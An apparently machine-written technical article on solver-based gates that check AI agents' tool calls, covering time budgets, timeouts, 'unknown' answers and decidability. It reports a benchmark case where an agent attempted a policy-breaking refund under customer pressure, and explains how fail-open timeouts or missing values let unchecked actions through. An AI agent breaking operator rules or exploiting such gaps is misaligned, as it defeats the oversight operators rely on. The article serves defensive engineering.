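# Solver-based checks on the actions of AI agents: time limits, timeouts and what happens when the solver does not answer

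## What a solver-based check on an agent's action is

A solver-based check is a safeguard for AI agents, systems in which a language model can not only write text but also take actions such as issuing refunds, deleting files or changing permissions. Before such an action runs, the check translates the operator's rules and the proposed action into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that works out whether the formulas are compatible. If they are, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the check blocks it. Solvers of this kind were developed largely in chip and software verification, where engineers can wait much longer for a result than a customer talking to an agent will. Solving time can also vary widely, even between formulas that look similar.

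### Tool calls and the gate

A language model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Ordinary software around the model then runs the function. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents used heavily in later work, simulates a shop whose agent has fifteen such functions. Seven of them change the shop's records. One of the seven, `return_delivered_order_items`, takes an order number, a list of items and the payment method that should receive the refund. When a customer wants to return a $54.04 water bottle, the correct call contains order #W2890441, item 2366567022 and the identifier of a credit card.

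*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) breaks this loop into steps. The model produces output, the surrounding software extracts the tool call, the tool runs, and the software adds the result to the model's next input. The loop ends when the output contains no tool call. Only running the tool changes the tools' data, so the gate, the component that permits or refuses each tool call, belongs immediately before that step.

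AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a gate that sits outside the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the operator cannot trust the model's plan, so the control has to be somewhere a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text the agent reads) cannot override it. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust than instructions to the model, but AWS considers them hard to audit when they are spread across many tools. They also tend to be incomplete. For example, the tools in τ-bench reject a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, but in the airline version of the test, the agent enters how many bags a passenger must pay for, and no code checks that number against the baggage policy.

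The gate has to respond before the action because many actions can't be undone. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of agents' tool calls as difficult or impossible to reverse. A refund to a stranger's account is one example. The gate is under time pressure because the refund and the customer have to wait while it runs. An overnight audit of yesterday's refunds could take eight hours without delaying anyone.

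### The refund rule

Take a shop whose refund tool needs an order, an amount and a payment method. The policy, meaning the set of rules the gate enforces, written in a formal language, contains one rule. The amount may not exceed the price the customer paid, and the money must go to the original payment method or to a gift card in the customer's account. The part about payment methods is τ-bench's own. The cap on the amount answers a worry that AWS raises about retail agents, refunds above an authorised limit. As a formula:

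```
amount ≤ paid  AND  (method = original  OR  method ∈ gift_cards)
```

The values of `amount` and `method` come from the tool call, so the model chose them and they may be wrong. The gate reads `paid`, `original` and `gift_cards` from the shop's database, which the model cannot talk into anything. Suppose the customer paid $54.04 by credit card and also has a gift card and a PayPal account on file. The agent proposes a refund of $54.04 to the credit card:

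```
54.04 ≤ 54.04  AND  (credit card = credit card  OR  ...)   →  true, permit
```

Now the agent proposes the same amount to PayPal:

```
54.04 ≤ 54.04  AND  (PayPal = credit card  OR  PayPal ∈ {gift card})   →  false, refuse
```

The PayPal case comes from a benchmark. Kamath and colleagues scripted a customer who paid by credit card, wants the refund on PayPal and threatens to complain if the agent cites company policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025, had the rule in its instructions but still attempted the PayPal refund. With the researchers' gate in place, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

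The formula for the payment rule, however, accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card", so by itself it would let through a gift card that belongs to someone else. In τ-bench, the tool's own check on the customer's profile should catch that. But a gate enforces only the formula, not the sentence it came from.

### What a solver does, and its three answers

Some comparisons and a database lookup were enough to check those two refunds without a solver. A solver becomes useful when part of the formula has no value yet.

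The simplest kind is a SAT (satisfiability) solver. It takes a formula of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and searches for values that make the whole formula true. Thirty variables allow about a billion combinations, but the solver avoids trying most of them because setting some variables forces the values of others, which rules out many combinations at once. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also involve types of data such as numbers, strings and arrays, so it can treat `amount ≤ paid` as arithmetic. Z3 and cvc5 are two well-known SMT solvers.

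SMT-LIB (2026), the standard that defines a common input language for these programs, also defines three possible answers. *Sat* means the solver has found values that make the formula true, such as 52 for "amount ≤ 54.04 and amount > 50". *Unsat* means the solver has established that no such values exist, as with "amount ≤ 54.04 and amount > 60". Trial and error could not establish this, because the result covers every number.

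*Unknown* means that the search was inconclusive, which is an ordinary outcome and doesn't indicate a malfunction. *SMT Solver Outputs*, a page in the cvc5 tutorial, lists two common causes. Either the solver hit a resource limit, or its method is incomplete for that class of formula, which can happen when a formula contains quantifiers such as "for every order". For some kinds of formula, no method can always finish with the right answer. A program can request the reason for an *unknown* result with a standard command.

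An unknown answer gives no information about whether the refund is acceptable. SMT-LIB lets a program ask the solver for values after unknown as well as after sat, but the values are guaranteed to satisfy the formula only after sat. A gate that checks only whether it received values, without reading the solver's answer, will treat unknown as sat.

### Evaluating a rule and solving for one

The gate decided the two refunds by rule evaluation. It had a value for everything in the rule, so it put the values in and read off true or false. This requires no search, so it takes a short and predictable time. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) builds its gates entirely this way, from small Python functions that read a call's arguments and the database. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports decisions within microseconds for a gate of the same type. AWS left loops out of Cedar, its policy language,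 and in common cases the time to evaluate a policy grows only in proportion to the size of the input. Rule evaluation can also take earlier calls into account. The monitor that He and colleagues built adds the proposed call to the list of calls so far, and can then check that the refund amount came from an earlier lookup of the same reservation.

Solving starts where a value is open. The calls an agent has not made yet are one source of open values. Suppose the shop also requires the agent to send a confirmation after every refund. When the agent proposes the refund, there is no confirmation, so plain evaluation of this rule over the calls so far gives false, and a gate that went by it would refuse every refund. Kamath and colleagues define compliance differently. Write τ for the calls so far, including the proposed one, and Ψ for the rules. Their gate gives the solver the formula

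```
τ AND Ψ
```

with all later calls left open, and permits the proposed call if the answer is sat, which means that at least one way of continuing satisfies every rule. Demanding that every continuation comply would be too strict, because the agent could nearly always do something forbidden later on. With the confirmation rule alone the answer is sat: refund, then confirm. Now add a rule against messaging customers who have opted out of messages. For such a customer no continuation works, the answer is unsat, and the gate refuses a refund that has not yet broken anything. Finding that out takes a search through possible futures, or at least an argument that covers them all.

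Open values also appear when someone examines the policy itself, before any agent has proposed anything. Does the refund rule permit a refund the shop would want to forbid? Let *a* and *b* be two refunds on the same water bottle:

```
a ≤ 54.04  AND  b ≤ 54.04  AND  a + b > 54.04
```

This formula is sat, with *a* and *b* both equal to 54.04. Each refund passes evaluation, but together they refund the bottle twice. τ-bench's shop also has a rule that the agent can return or exchange a delivered order only once. Adding that rule forces the second refund to be zero, which makes the formula unsat.

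Such questions reveal errors that readers miss. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a refund tool with a limit of "$500 or less", but the policy printed underneath requires the amount to be below 500. A search for an amount that the description allows and the policy refuses would find only $500. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) announced a tool that uses Z3 to search for such mistakes in policies written in Google's Common Expression Language. It returns Verified, Violated (with an input that demonstrates the problem) or Inconclusive, so it too can fail to give a definite answer. AWS similarly uses solver-style analysis when someone writes or attaches a policy, and plain evaluation on each call.

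The meaning of sat depends on the question. In the check on future calls, sat permits the refund, but in the check on the policy it means there is a hole. This difference is very important for a gate that runs a solver on each call with some values missing. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, built such a gate with Z3. The known values go into the formula and the solver looks for values for the rest. Sat permits the call and unsat blocks it, so a missing value makes the call more likely to be permitted. If the gate failed to fill in `paid`, a $5,000 refund for the water bottle would come out sat, because the solver could set `paid` to $5,000.

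Winston and colleagues had a similar problem. An automatic translation of an airline's policy allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but did not rule out later ones, so the solver let forbidden cancellations through until the researchers tightened the rules by hand. Another way to handle the missing price is to search for values that would make the call *break* the rule, and to permit the call only if the solver returns unsat, meaning that no such values exist. The $5,000 refund then fails the check, because the customer might have paid less.

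### A language model as the judge

Many agents have a third kind of check, in which a second language model reads the proposed action and outputs a judgment, without any evaluation or solving. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), this model reads the entire conversation before each call that would change something, goes through a checklist made from the written policy, and passes or blocks the call. It can apply rules that nobody has managed to write as a formula, but it is slow for a gate. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt the method, it added 74% to the average time of a simulated conversation.

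The larger difference is in how reliable the answer is. A judge model nearly always produces a verdict, but the verdict may be wrong, whereas a sat or unsat from a correct solver is right about the formula it received. He and colleagues tested a judge model, NeMo Guardrails, with four agent models on airline tasks, and between 60% and 82% of the tasks finished without a violation. Their own system, which evaluates formulas, reached 100%. The scoring used the same formulas that the system enforces, which makes that figure less impressive, but no judge model can guarantee even that much.

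The solver does not check whether the formula matches the world, and that match can depend on a language model. Winston and colleagues, for example, used one to extract the values for their formulas from the conversation. If the model misreads the price paid, the solver will reason correctly but from the wrong price.

### Responding and answering

The time budget is the longest delay the whole check may add to an action, including database lookups and other work outside the solver. The time limit is the point at which the gate stops the solver and treats the check as unanswered. When a check gives no answer, a gate that fails open lets the action run, and one that fails closed refuses it.

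With a working clock and one of those two defaults, any gate can respond on time, even if it refuses every refund without checking it. When all the values in the refund rule are filled in, a prompt response is, in practice, also a real answer from the solver. When some values are open, the solver may still be searching when the time limit arrives, and the gate's response then depends on its default, not on the refund. The remaining question is whether the solver can answer within the limit.

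## Setting the time budget for a check

To set the solver's time limit, an engineer has to decide how long the agent can wait for the whole check and subtract the time the rest of the check takes. The engineer then has to find out how often the solver would exceed that limit.

### How long an agent can wait

Agents that run on language models are already slow. *ActPlane* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules inside the operating system, puts a single model turn at 2 to 10 seconds. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) timed rounds of agent work with five models and found medians from 4.6 to 29.2 seconds. A check of 100 milliseconds (ms) adds 1% to 5% to a turn of 2 to 10 seconds, and a customer waiting for a refund is unlikely to notice. Coding agents also wait for their tools. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 4 to 6 seconds for an ordinary shell command. But a long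 coding task may need 200 tool calls. Checking each call adds 20 seconds to the task if a check takes 100 ms, and more than three minutes if it takes one second.

Some gates check the text as the model writes it, so the delay repeats with every token (a word or piece of a word). A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces one every 20 ms. If a 100 ms check held up each token, the text would take six times as long.

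Machine control and fast trading allow even less time for a check. A motor controller that issues 1,000 corrections a second has 1 ms for each, including the time to compute the correction. A gate can evaluate a simple rule in that time, but it can't count on finishing a network call, let alone a search of unknown length.

On some commercial platforms, the vendor sets the time limit or the range it must fall within. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building business agents, can send each proposed tool call to an outside security service, and Microsoft's *external security provider* page states that the service has one second to decide. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for the equivalent connection lists an allowed range of 10 ms to 10 seconds.

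### The work around the solver

Before the solver starts, the gate has to intercept the call, fetch the current state of the order, extract any values that exist only in the conversation, and build the formula. After the solver finishes, the gate has to log the decision. Timings from gates without a solver show how long some of these steps take.

In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) sent 1,000 consecutive tool calls through a gate that scans arguments for known attack patterns and then applies the operator's rules. The median delay was 8.3 ms, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 ms. These figures cover extracting the call, the round trip to the gate and the decision. The gate was deployed locally, so one in another data centre would be slower.

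Deciding whether to allow an action can take a tiny part of the total time a gate adds. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that tracks which sequences of tool calls a task permits. Its rule checks took less than 1 ms, while intercepting and logging the calls added 15 to 45 ms. *CATP* (2026) measured a gate for two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, that runs as a separate process. Loading the policy, evaluating it and writing a durable log added a median of 85 ms. That was about 60% more than the process took with no policy, so the process without a policy must have taken around 140 ms. A gate that stays running between calls can avoid much of this time.

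The time that logging takes is easy to underestimate. In *Persona-Execution Separation*, an audit entry took about 0.05 ms in an in-memory test version and 6.3 ms in the real product, which wrote to a database. Delay can also grow with the size of the action. In *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026), the median delay rose from 0.2 to 5.5 ms when the number of ledger lines in a transaction increased from 2 to 256. This result overturned an earlier claim of sub-millisecond overhead, which came from a small example. A shop should therefore test its gate on its largest orders as well as on single water bottles.

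Suppose the shop allows one second for the whole check, as Microsoft does. A first budget for the refund rule could look like this:

| Work | Allowance |
|---|---|
| Intercepting the call and returning the decision | 50 ms |
| Reading `paid`, `original` and `gift_cards` from the database | 100 ms |
| Extracting values from the conversation | none needed |
| Building the formula | 20 ms |
| Logging | 30 ms |
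| Solving | 800 ms |

The allowances are assumptions that the shop would replace with its own measurements, and they have to cover slow cases. If each of the four allowances outside the solver is too short for at most 1 check in 10,000, then at most 4 checks in 10,000 overrun one or more of them, whether or not the delays tend to occur together. It is safer still to start one clock when the call arrives and give the solver only the time that remains. The gate should also stop the solver a little before the 800 ms are up, because stopping takes time.

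Besides lengthening the wait, a longer budget makes it more likely that the gate will rely on an outdated record. The gate reads the order before it starts solving, and the order can change while the solver is running. If a human colleague refunds the water bottle during that time, the gate may approve a second refund.

### Language models inside the check

The refund rule needs nothing from the conversation, which saves more time than any other item in the table. Li and colleagues' gate uses an SMT solver to check an agent's actions against rules that start out as ordinary text. They timed its stages and found these averages per run:

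| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Turning the record of tool calls into facts | 0.06 s |
| Translating the written rules with a language model | 4.05 s |
| Checking with the solver | 0.27 s |
| Total | 4.38 s |

The check took 4.38 seconds, and the language model's translation of the rules accounted for 92.5% of that. The shell command being checked takes about as long, so the check could nearly double the wait, though Li and colleagues call the overhead "effectively free" at the pace of agents. Their suggestion to store the translated rules is more convincing, because the other two stages take only about a third of a second.

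Translation can sometimes be done before the agent acts. Tiffany and colleagues have a language model write a new policy for each task before the agent begins. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and software tasks, this took 148 seconds per task on average. That time doesn't delay any single action, but the user still waits. Tasks took 679 seconds with the gate and 548 without it. A shop with fixed refund rules can write its policy once, before it opens.

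A judge model puts a language model into every check. OpenAI's *prompt injection detection* page documents a judge that compares tool calls with what the user asked for, and lists its delays with several models from 2025:

| Judge model | Median | 95% of checks finish within |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.5 s | 2.6 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.7 s | 2.3 s |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 s | 6.7 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.9 s | 9.0 s |

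A smaller model is not reliably faster, as GPT-5 mini shows. Every median is above one second, so more than half of these checks would miss Copilot Studio's time limit. By default, Copilot Studio then lets the tool run, so an operator could see this judge work in a demonstration and still have most actions go through without a verdict. Newer models may be faster, but the operator would have to measure that.

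Google now sells a judge of this kind. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, reported in November that it was available as a preview. According to Google Cloud's *semantic governance overview*, a gateway intercepts the model's response and sends the agent's proposed tool call to the judge, along with the chat history and the operator's plain-English rules. One example rule forbids automatic refunds above $75, so the judge rejects a refund of $89.

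Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* page shows a log entry for an approved refund, in which the judge used 1,816 input tokens and 43 output tokens. The input includes the chat history, so it grows with the conversation, and the delay may grow too. The judge can't evaluate streamed responses, so the agent's model has to finish its response before the check begins. The page doesn't give a typical delay, but operators can turn on a trace that records the delay of each request.

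They would need that figure to set the limit. The sample in Google Cloud's *Configure an authorization extension*, a general guide to connecting outside checks, sets a limit of 0.1 seconds. That is plausible for a rule lookup, but with a judge as slow as OpenAI's, practically every check would time out. Since the sample also blocks any action whose check times out, the agent could do almost nothing.

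Narrower questions reduce how often the judge is needed. Tiffany and colleagues use a judge only for conditions that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks for studying prompt injection, their gate sent the judge an average of 0.6 questions per task. This added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds per task depending on the model, or roughly 2 to 6 seconds per question.

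### The cost of a refusal

When the gate refuses an action, the agent's model has to read the refusal and propose another action. Tiffany and colleagues measured this extra turn at 4.4 to 8.5 seconds on AgentDojo and 7.2 to 10.7 seconds on Toolathlon. Their gate refused 2.16 actions per Toolathlon task, so refusals added about 16 to 23 seconds per task. The rule checks that led to these refusals took less than a millisecond each.

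Refusals probably also explain part of an odd result from Yu and colleagues. Simulated airline conversations took 21.3 seconds on average with their microsecond gate and 20.1 without it. A few extra model turns can account for that 1.2-second difference, but a few tool calls' worth of microsecond checks can't. With a judge model instead of the gate, the average was 37.1 seconds. The judge made 347 decisions in 250 conversations, so each decision came with about 11 extra seconds, far more than the delays OpenAI lists for most models. Those 11 seconds include the time the agent spent trying again after refusals, which were half of the decisions.

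Retrying after a refusal doesn't always help. In Tiffany and colleagues' tests, agents got past 84% of refusals on Toolathlon within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 31% of refusals were followed by a permitted call, mostly because the gate had blocked the one action the task required. Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, found lower recovery rates on τ-bench with two small open models, from 21% in simpler tasks down to almost zero in complex retail ones. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that nobody has independently replicated that study, and the Toolathlon results suggest that its low recovery rates don't hold for all agents and tasks. A timeout may still be harder to recover from than the refusals in either set of tests, because it doesn't identify a violation for the agent to correct.

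The cost of a refusal changes how long the solver should run. Suppose the gate fails closed, most checks finish within 50 ms, and 5% need 300 ms. A limit of 50 ms looks disciplined. But if each refusal costs 7 seconds, the limit adds an average of 350 ms per check:

```
stop at 50 ms:    5% × 7,000 ms = 350 ms per check
wait to 300 ms:   5% ×   250 ms = 12.5 ms per check
```

More generally, if a refusal delays the agent by *R* seconds, waiting a little longer saves time as long as the solver's chance of finishing is above 1/*R* per second. With the delays that Tiffany and colleagues measured, that threshold is between 9% (for 10.7 seconds) and 23% (for 4.4 seconds). The calculation leaves out tasks that fail because of a refusal, and counting them would justify waiting even longer. The calculation is useless for a gate that fails open, because a timeout there reduces safety rather than causing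 a delay.

### Why the median says little

A time limit affects the slowest checks, and the median delay does not show how long those take. *Gate AI* (2026) reports on a security filter for language models in which a quick first stage settles about 90% of requests and passes the rest to a second stage. The median delay is 53 ms, the 90th percentile is 60 ms, and the 95th percentile is 571 ms.

The median is a poor guide to setting the limit. A limit of 100 ms is well above it but would cut off about one request in ten, and a task with 20 such checks would have an 88% chance of losing at least one. The mean, 104 ms, is no better, since hardly any requests take close to that long. Even the 99.9th percentile, 685 ms, applies only to servers that are already warm and not overloaded. A burst of requests would raise it, and slow solver queries can cause such a burst by occupying the machines that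 other checks need.

Solver-based gates are likely to have less regular delays than a filter with two fixed stages, so an engineer can't set the limit from an average such as Li and colleagues' 0.27 seconds, or from a short test. Yuan and colleagues' 1,000 calls are enough to estimate the 95th percentile reasonably well, but only one of them falls in the slowest 0.1%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 check in 1,000 exceeds the limit, an engineer needs about 3,000 representative checks without a timeout, because 0.999^3000 is about 5%.

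### From task length to a tolerable timeout rate

One timeout in 1,000 checks sounds rare, but an agent faces the risk again with every call. If each check times out with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task with *n* checks meets at least one timeout with probability

```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If a task makes 200 solver calls and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of timing out, independently of the others, the chance of at least one timeout is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. When a call times out, the gate either lets the action through unchecked or refuses it without a reason.

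By the same formula, if the operator accepts a timeout in a share *q* of tasks, each check can time out with probability at most 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*n*), which is about *q*/*n* when *q* is small. A task with ten times as many checks therefore needs a timeout rate per check about ten times lower.

| Checks in the task | Tasks with a timeout, at 1 in 1,000 checks | Rate needed to keep this to 1 task in 100 |
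|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 1 in 500 |
| 20 | 2% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 200 | 18% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |

Most AgentDojo tasks finish within five turns, whereas Toolathlon tasks take dozens, so the same gate could be adequate for one and annoying on the other. Timeouts aren't independent in practice, because an order with hundreds of items may produce a slow formula every time the agent touches it, which concentrates the timeouts in fewer tasks. The share of affected tasks cannot exceed *n* × *p*, here 20%, but a customer with a huge order might never get a refund. Operators should therefore look at the rate for each kind of task as well as the overall rate.

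The solver's time limit has to be at least as long as the percentile of its measured times that corresponds to the tolerable timeout rate. For a 200-call task and a target of 1 affected task in 100, the limit has to be long enough for 19,999 of 20,000 checks to finish. If that limit is longer than the 800 ms in the refund budget, the shop can allow a longer wait, simplify the rules or send fewer calls to the solver.

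The last option can avoid many checks in customer service, where many calls only look something up. Yu and colleagues ran their judge only on calls that would change something, which came to 1.4 decisions per conversation. If a solver that times out on 1 check in 1,000 replaced the judge, about 0.14% of conversations would have a timeout. A shop with 10,000 conversations a day would have around 14 unanswered checks a day, few enough for staff to look at each one. Coding agents benefit less, because a large share of their shell commands can change files.

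## Why solver run times are hard to predict

Nobody can tell from a formula how long a solver will take, so an operator has to measure run times. Because of how solvers search, two formulas of the same length can differ in run time by a factor of thousands, and so can two copies of one formula with the lines in a different order.

### One search, step by step

*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an SMT solver with code short enough for a reader to follow. Its SAT solver passes each choice of true-or-false values to separate modules, called theory solvers, which check whether the values are consistent with the rules of arithmetic or equality. Z3 has the same basic design, but it has about 519,000 lines of code to Sundance's 13,600, and many more heuristics (rules of thumb about what to try next).

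Take again the two refunds *a* and *b* on one water bottle, of which only one may pay anything:

```
a ≤ 54.04  AND  b ≤ 54.04  AND  a + b > 54.04  AND  (a = 0  OR  b = 0)
```

The SAT solver treats each of the five comparisons as a true-or-false variable and ignores what is being compared.

1. Propagate: the first three comparisons stand alone, so they have to be true.
2. Consult the theory solver: the arithmetic module confirms that the three can hold together, for example with both refunds at 54.04.
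3. Guess: nothing forces either side of the "or", so the solver tries *a* = 0.
4. Find a conflict: the arithmetic module reports that *a* = 0, *b* ≤ 54.04 and *a* + *b* > 54.04 cannot all be true.
5. Learn: the SAT solver adds this fact to the formula as a new clause, so it will never try that combination again.
6. Backtrack: the solver undoes its guess. The new clause makes *a* = 0 false, and the "or" then forces *b* = 0.
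7. Find another conflict: *b* = 0 clashes with *a* ≤ 54.04 and *a* + *b* > 54.04. No guess remains to undo, so the answer is unsat.

An order with 40 items, each of which the customer may or may not have returned, has 2^40 combinations, more than a trillion. How many of them the solver visits depends on how many it can rule out from each conflict it finds. A conflict that involves two items rules out a quarter of all combinations, while one that involves all 40 rules out exactly one. Suppose the gate has lost the list of returned items, and the solver has to check whether any set of items adds up to the proposed refund of $312.47. Whether a set hits that total depends on nearly every price in it, so the conflicts tend to involve many items and each rules out few combinations.

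The theory solvers can also take a long time. Over the real numbers, the arithmetic module can use the simplex method, which is usually fast. When the values have to be integers, the module first ignores that requirement. If it gets *x* = 2.5, it splits the problem into *x* ≤ 2 and *x* ≥ 3 and tries both. Splitting alone may never finish. For example, the equation 2*x* = 2*y* + 1 has no integer solutions, but splitting always leaves a range with fractional ones. In practice, solvers add other tests, such as one for divisibility.

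A rule that begins "for every refund" creates more work. The solver replaces the variable with particular terms, such as refund 1 and refund 2, and passes the resulting clauses, called instances, to the SAT solver. There are infinitely many possible instances, and each may contain new terms that lead to more instances. According to Shah and colleagues, the heuristics for choosing instances largely determine how well existing solvers perform on large verification queries.

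### Three causes of a missing answer

The search through combinations of the 40 returned items must end, because there are finitely many of them. The formulas belong to a decidable fragment, so the solver will always produce an answer if it has enough time. But every known method takes exponential time on some formulas of this kind, so the solver may take hours for one order and a millisecond for the next, and the answer may not come while the customer is waiting.

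A small extension of the refund rule removes even that guarantee. Suppose customers can buy several bottles and return some of them. The refund may not exceed the price of the returned bottles, with all amounts in whole cents:

```
amount ≤ returned × price  AND  returned ≤ bought
```

If the database supplies a price of 5,404 cents and only `returned` is unknown, the product is 5,404 times `returned`, and the formula stays linear. If `price` is also missing, the formula multiplies two unknown integers, which puts the rule in an undecidable fragment.

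The proof goes back to Hilbert's tenth problem, which David Hilbert posed in 1900. It asked for a general method to determine whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no such method exists, using earlier results by Robinson, Davis and Putnam, as *Quadratic Equations in Graph Products of Groups and the Exponent of Periodicity* (2026) recounts. Their combined work turns any computer program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts, and no method can determine for every program whether it halts. A policy language that can multiply unknown integers can express all these equations, so no solver will ever settle every rule in it. The restriction to integers causes the problem, since Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides all polynomial constraints over the real numbers.

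A solver can also give up early. Ding and Zhang, in a paper on formulas that defeat solvers, describe SMT solvers as inherently incomplete, because they rely on heuristics and return unknown where these fail. The formula doesn't have to be difficult. Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, constructed this one:

```
A(0)  OR  B(0)
for every x:  NOT A(x)  AND  NOT B(x)
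```

A(*x*) can be read as "refund *x* went to a gift card" and B(*x*) as "refund *x* went to the original card". The first line puts refund 0 on one of the two cards, and the second rules out both, so the formula is unsat. With random guesses, Z3 returned unsat half the time and unknown the other half. An annotation in the formula limited Z3 to creating an instance of the second line only where it met a term of the form A(…). If the search first reached a branch in which B(0) was true, Z3 treated A(0) as irrelevant and created no instance, so it found no contradiction and returned unknown.

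A longer time limit can help when a formula in a decidable fragment is slow to solve, and it may or may not help in an undecidable fragment. It does not help if the solver has already stopped without an answer. A timeout does not show which kind of fragment the formula is in, but an "unknown" result returned long before the limit usually indicates incompleteness.

### Which rules fall into which fragment

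| Fragment | Example with open values | Can some procedure answer every case? | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | each item: returned or exchanged, never both | Yes | Exponential search in the worst case |
| Linear real arithmetic | *a* + *b* ≤ 54.04 | Yes | Usually fast; "or" adds search |
| Linear integer arithmetic | the same in whole cents | Yes | Extra splitting to reach whole numbers |
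| Bit-vectors (integers of fixed width, as in a processor) | `returned × price` in 64 bits | Yes, since the values are finite | Multiplication, division and remainder |
| Non-linear integer arithmetic | `returned × price`, both open, no upper limit | No | Some searches never end |
| String equations, with or without regular patterns | `folder + "/" + name = path` | Yes | Very costly in the worst case |
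| String equations with constraints that relate lengths | `reference` is twice as long as `order_id` | Unknown | No guarantee either way |
| The same, in "straight-line" form | each open string has one definition, built from earlier ones | Yes | Memory use can grow exponentially |
| String equations with context-free patterns | brackets nested to any depth, as in JSON | No | Some searches never end |
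| Quantified formulas | "for every refund on the order" | No in general; yes for some parts, such as linear integer arithmetic alone | Choosing instances |

For string problems, a small difference in the kind of constraint can determine whether the problem is decidable. This matters for checks on agents because file paths, email addresses and shell commands are all strings. In 1977 Gennadiĭ Makanin proved that a procedure can decide whether an equation between strings with unknown parts has a solution. *Quadratic word equations with regular constraints and the exponent of periodicity* (2025) describes how later work extended this result to regular constraints, simple patterns such as "starts with /home/". *Visibly Pushdown Languages in Groups* (2026) reports that the problem becomes undecidable with context-free constraints, which allow somewhat more complex patterns.

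In October 2026, *The Diophantine Problem with constraints in some free-by-cyclic groups* (2026) still called string equations with linear length constraints "a major open question". The difficulty comes from rules that compare the lengths of strings whose values are unknown. A fixed limit such as "at most 20 characters" does not cause this difficulty, because a regular pattern can express it.

Many practical rules avoid the open question because they fall in the straight-line fragment, where each string is built once from parts that already exist. *The Power of Regular Constraint Propagation* (2025) reports that this fragment stays decidable with length constraints. The worst-case running time is still enormous. *OSTRICH2* (2025) presents a string solver that is complete for the fragment "in principle", provided it applies its rules in a suitable order, and failures are rare in practice.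 The set of constraints known to be decidable is also still growing. *Negated String Containment is Decidable* (2025) added "must not contain", a form that many policies use.

### Undecidable but fast, decidable but slow

Undecidability is a property of a whole fragment. It means that no single procedure answers every formula in it, and says nothing about how long a particular formula takes. Cebeci and colleagues illustrate Z3's search with this formula, which contains a product of two open numbers:

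```
x < 0  AND  y < 0  AND  (x + y > 0  OR  x · y < 0)
```

Two negative numbers have a negative sum and a positive product, so both sides of the "or" fail, and Z3 needs one guess to determine this.

The extended refund rule gives a more useful case. A shop might want to establish that a refund for returned bottles can never exceed the price of all the bottles in the order:

```
0 ≤ returned ≤ bought  AND  0 ≤ price
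     →   0 ≤ returned × price ≤ bought × price
```

Ke, Wu and Li (2026) discuss a formula of this shape in *SCHWARZ*, a system that helps language models write proofs about programs. They call it a small fact over the integers, even though the fragment is undecidable there. The same statement about bit-vectors is in a decidable fragment but is much harder for a solver to use. The standard method gives every bit its own true-or-false variable, so long multiplication of two 64-bit numbers involves 4,096 products of single bits, plus the carries, and none of these directly expresses the fact that fewer bottles cost less. Using bit-vectors also changes the formula's meaning, because a large enough product wraps around to a small number. Ke and colleagues therefore advise using bit-vectors only for rules in which such effects matter.

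Run times can be erratic even for tiny decidable formulas. Cebeci and colleagues reduced one troublesome query to 14 lines and four 32-bit numbers. The time Z3 took still depended heavily on a constant in a redundant line. Z3 had automatically translated everything into bits, and when the researchers switched that translation off, it returned an answer at once for any constant.

An operator can make the extended refund rule decidable by capping `returned` at 100 and `price` at $10,000. That leaves 100 million combinations, so a search must eventually end, but it may take longer than 800 ms.

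### Heavy tails

*Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Gomes, Selman and colleagues, 2000) provides the best-known evidence on how widely search times vary. When a solver's heuristic rates several guesses as equally good, it usually picks one by a fixed rule. Gomes and colleagues made the solver pick at random instead and ran it 10,000 times on the same problem, so any difference between runs had to come from the order of the guesses.

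One problem was to complete an 11-by-11 grid, with 30% of the cells already filled in, so that every symbol appeared once in each row and column. Half the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still going after 100,000. The median quickly settled at 1, while the mean kept jumping as more runs came in, because occasionally a single run took more backtracks than all the earlier ones combined. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, but 5% had not found a solution after a million.

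Gomes and colleagues modelled these results with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the chance of a very long run falls only as a power of its length:

```
P(more than x backtracks) ≈ C · x^(−α),   with 0 < α < 2
```

If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so no amount of sampling would make the average settle down.

Bad early guesses can produce this shape. If the solver makes a wrong guess near the start and the contradiction shows up only after *d* more guesses, the solver has to search the whole region below the wrong guess before it can undo it. If each extra level is half as likely as the one before but makes the region four times as large, the chance of landing in a region larger than 4^*d* is 2^(−*d*). The chance of landing in a region larger than *x* is therefore *x*^(−0.5).

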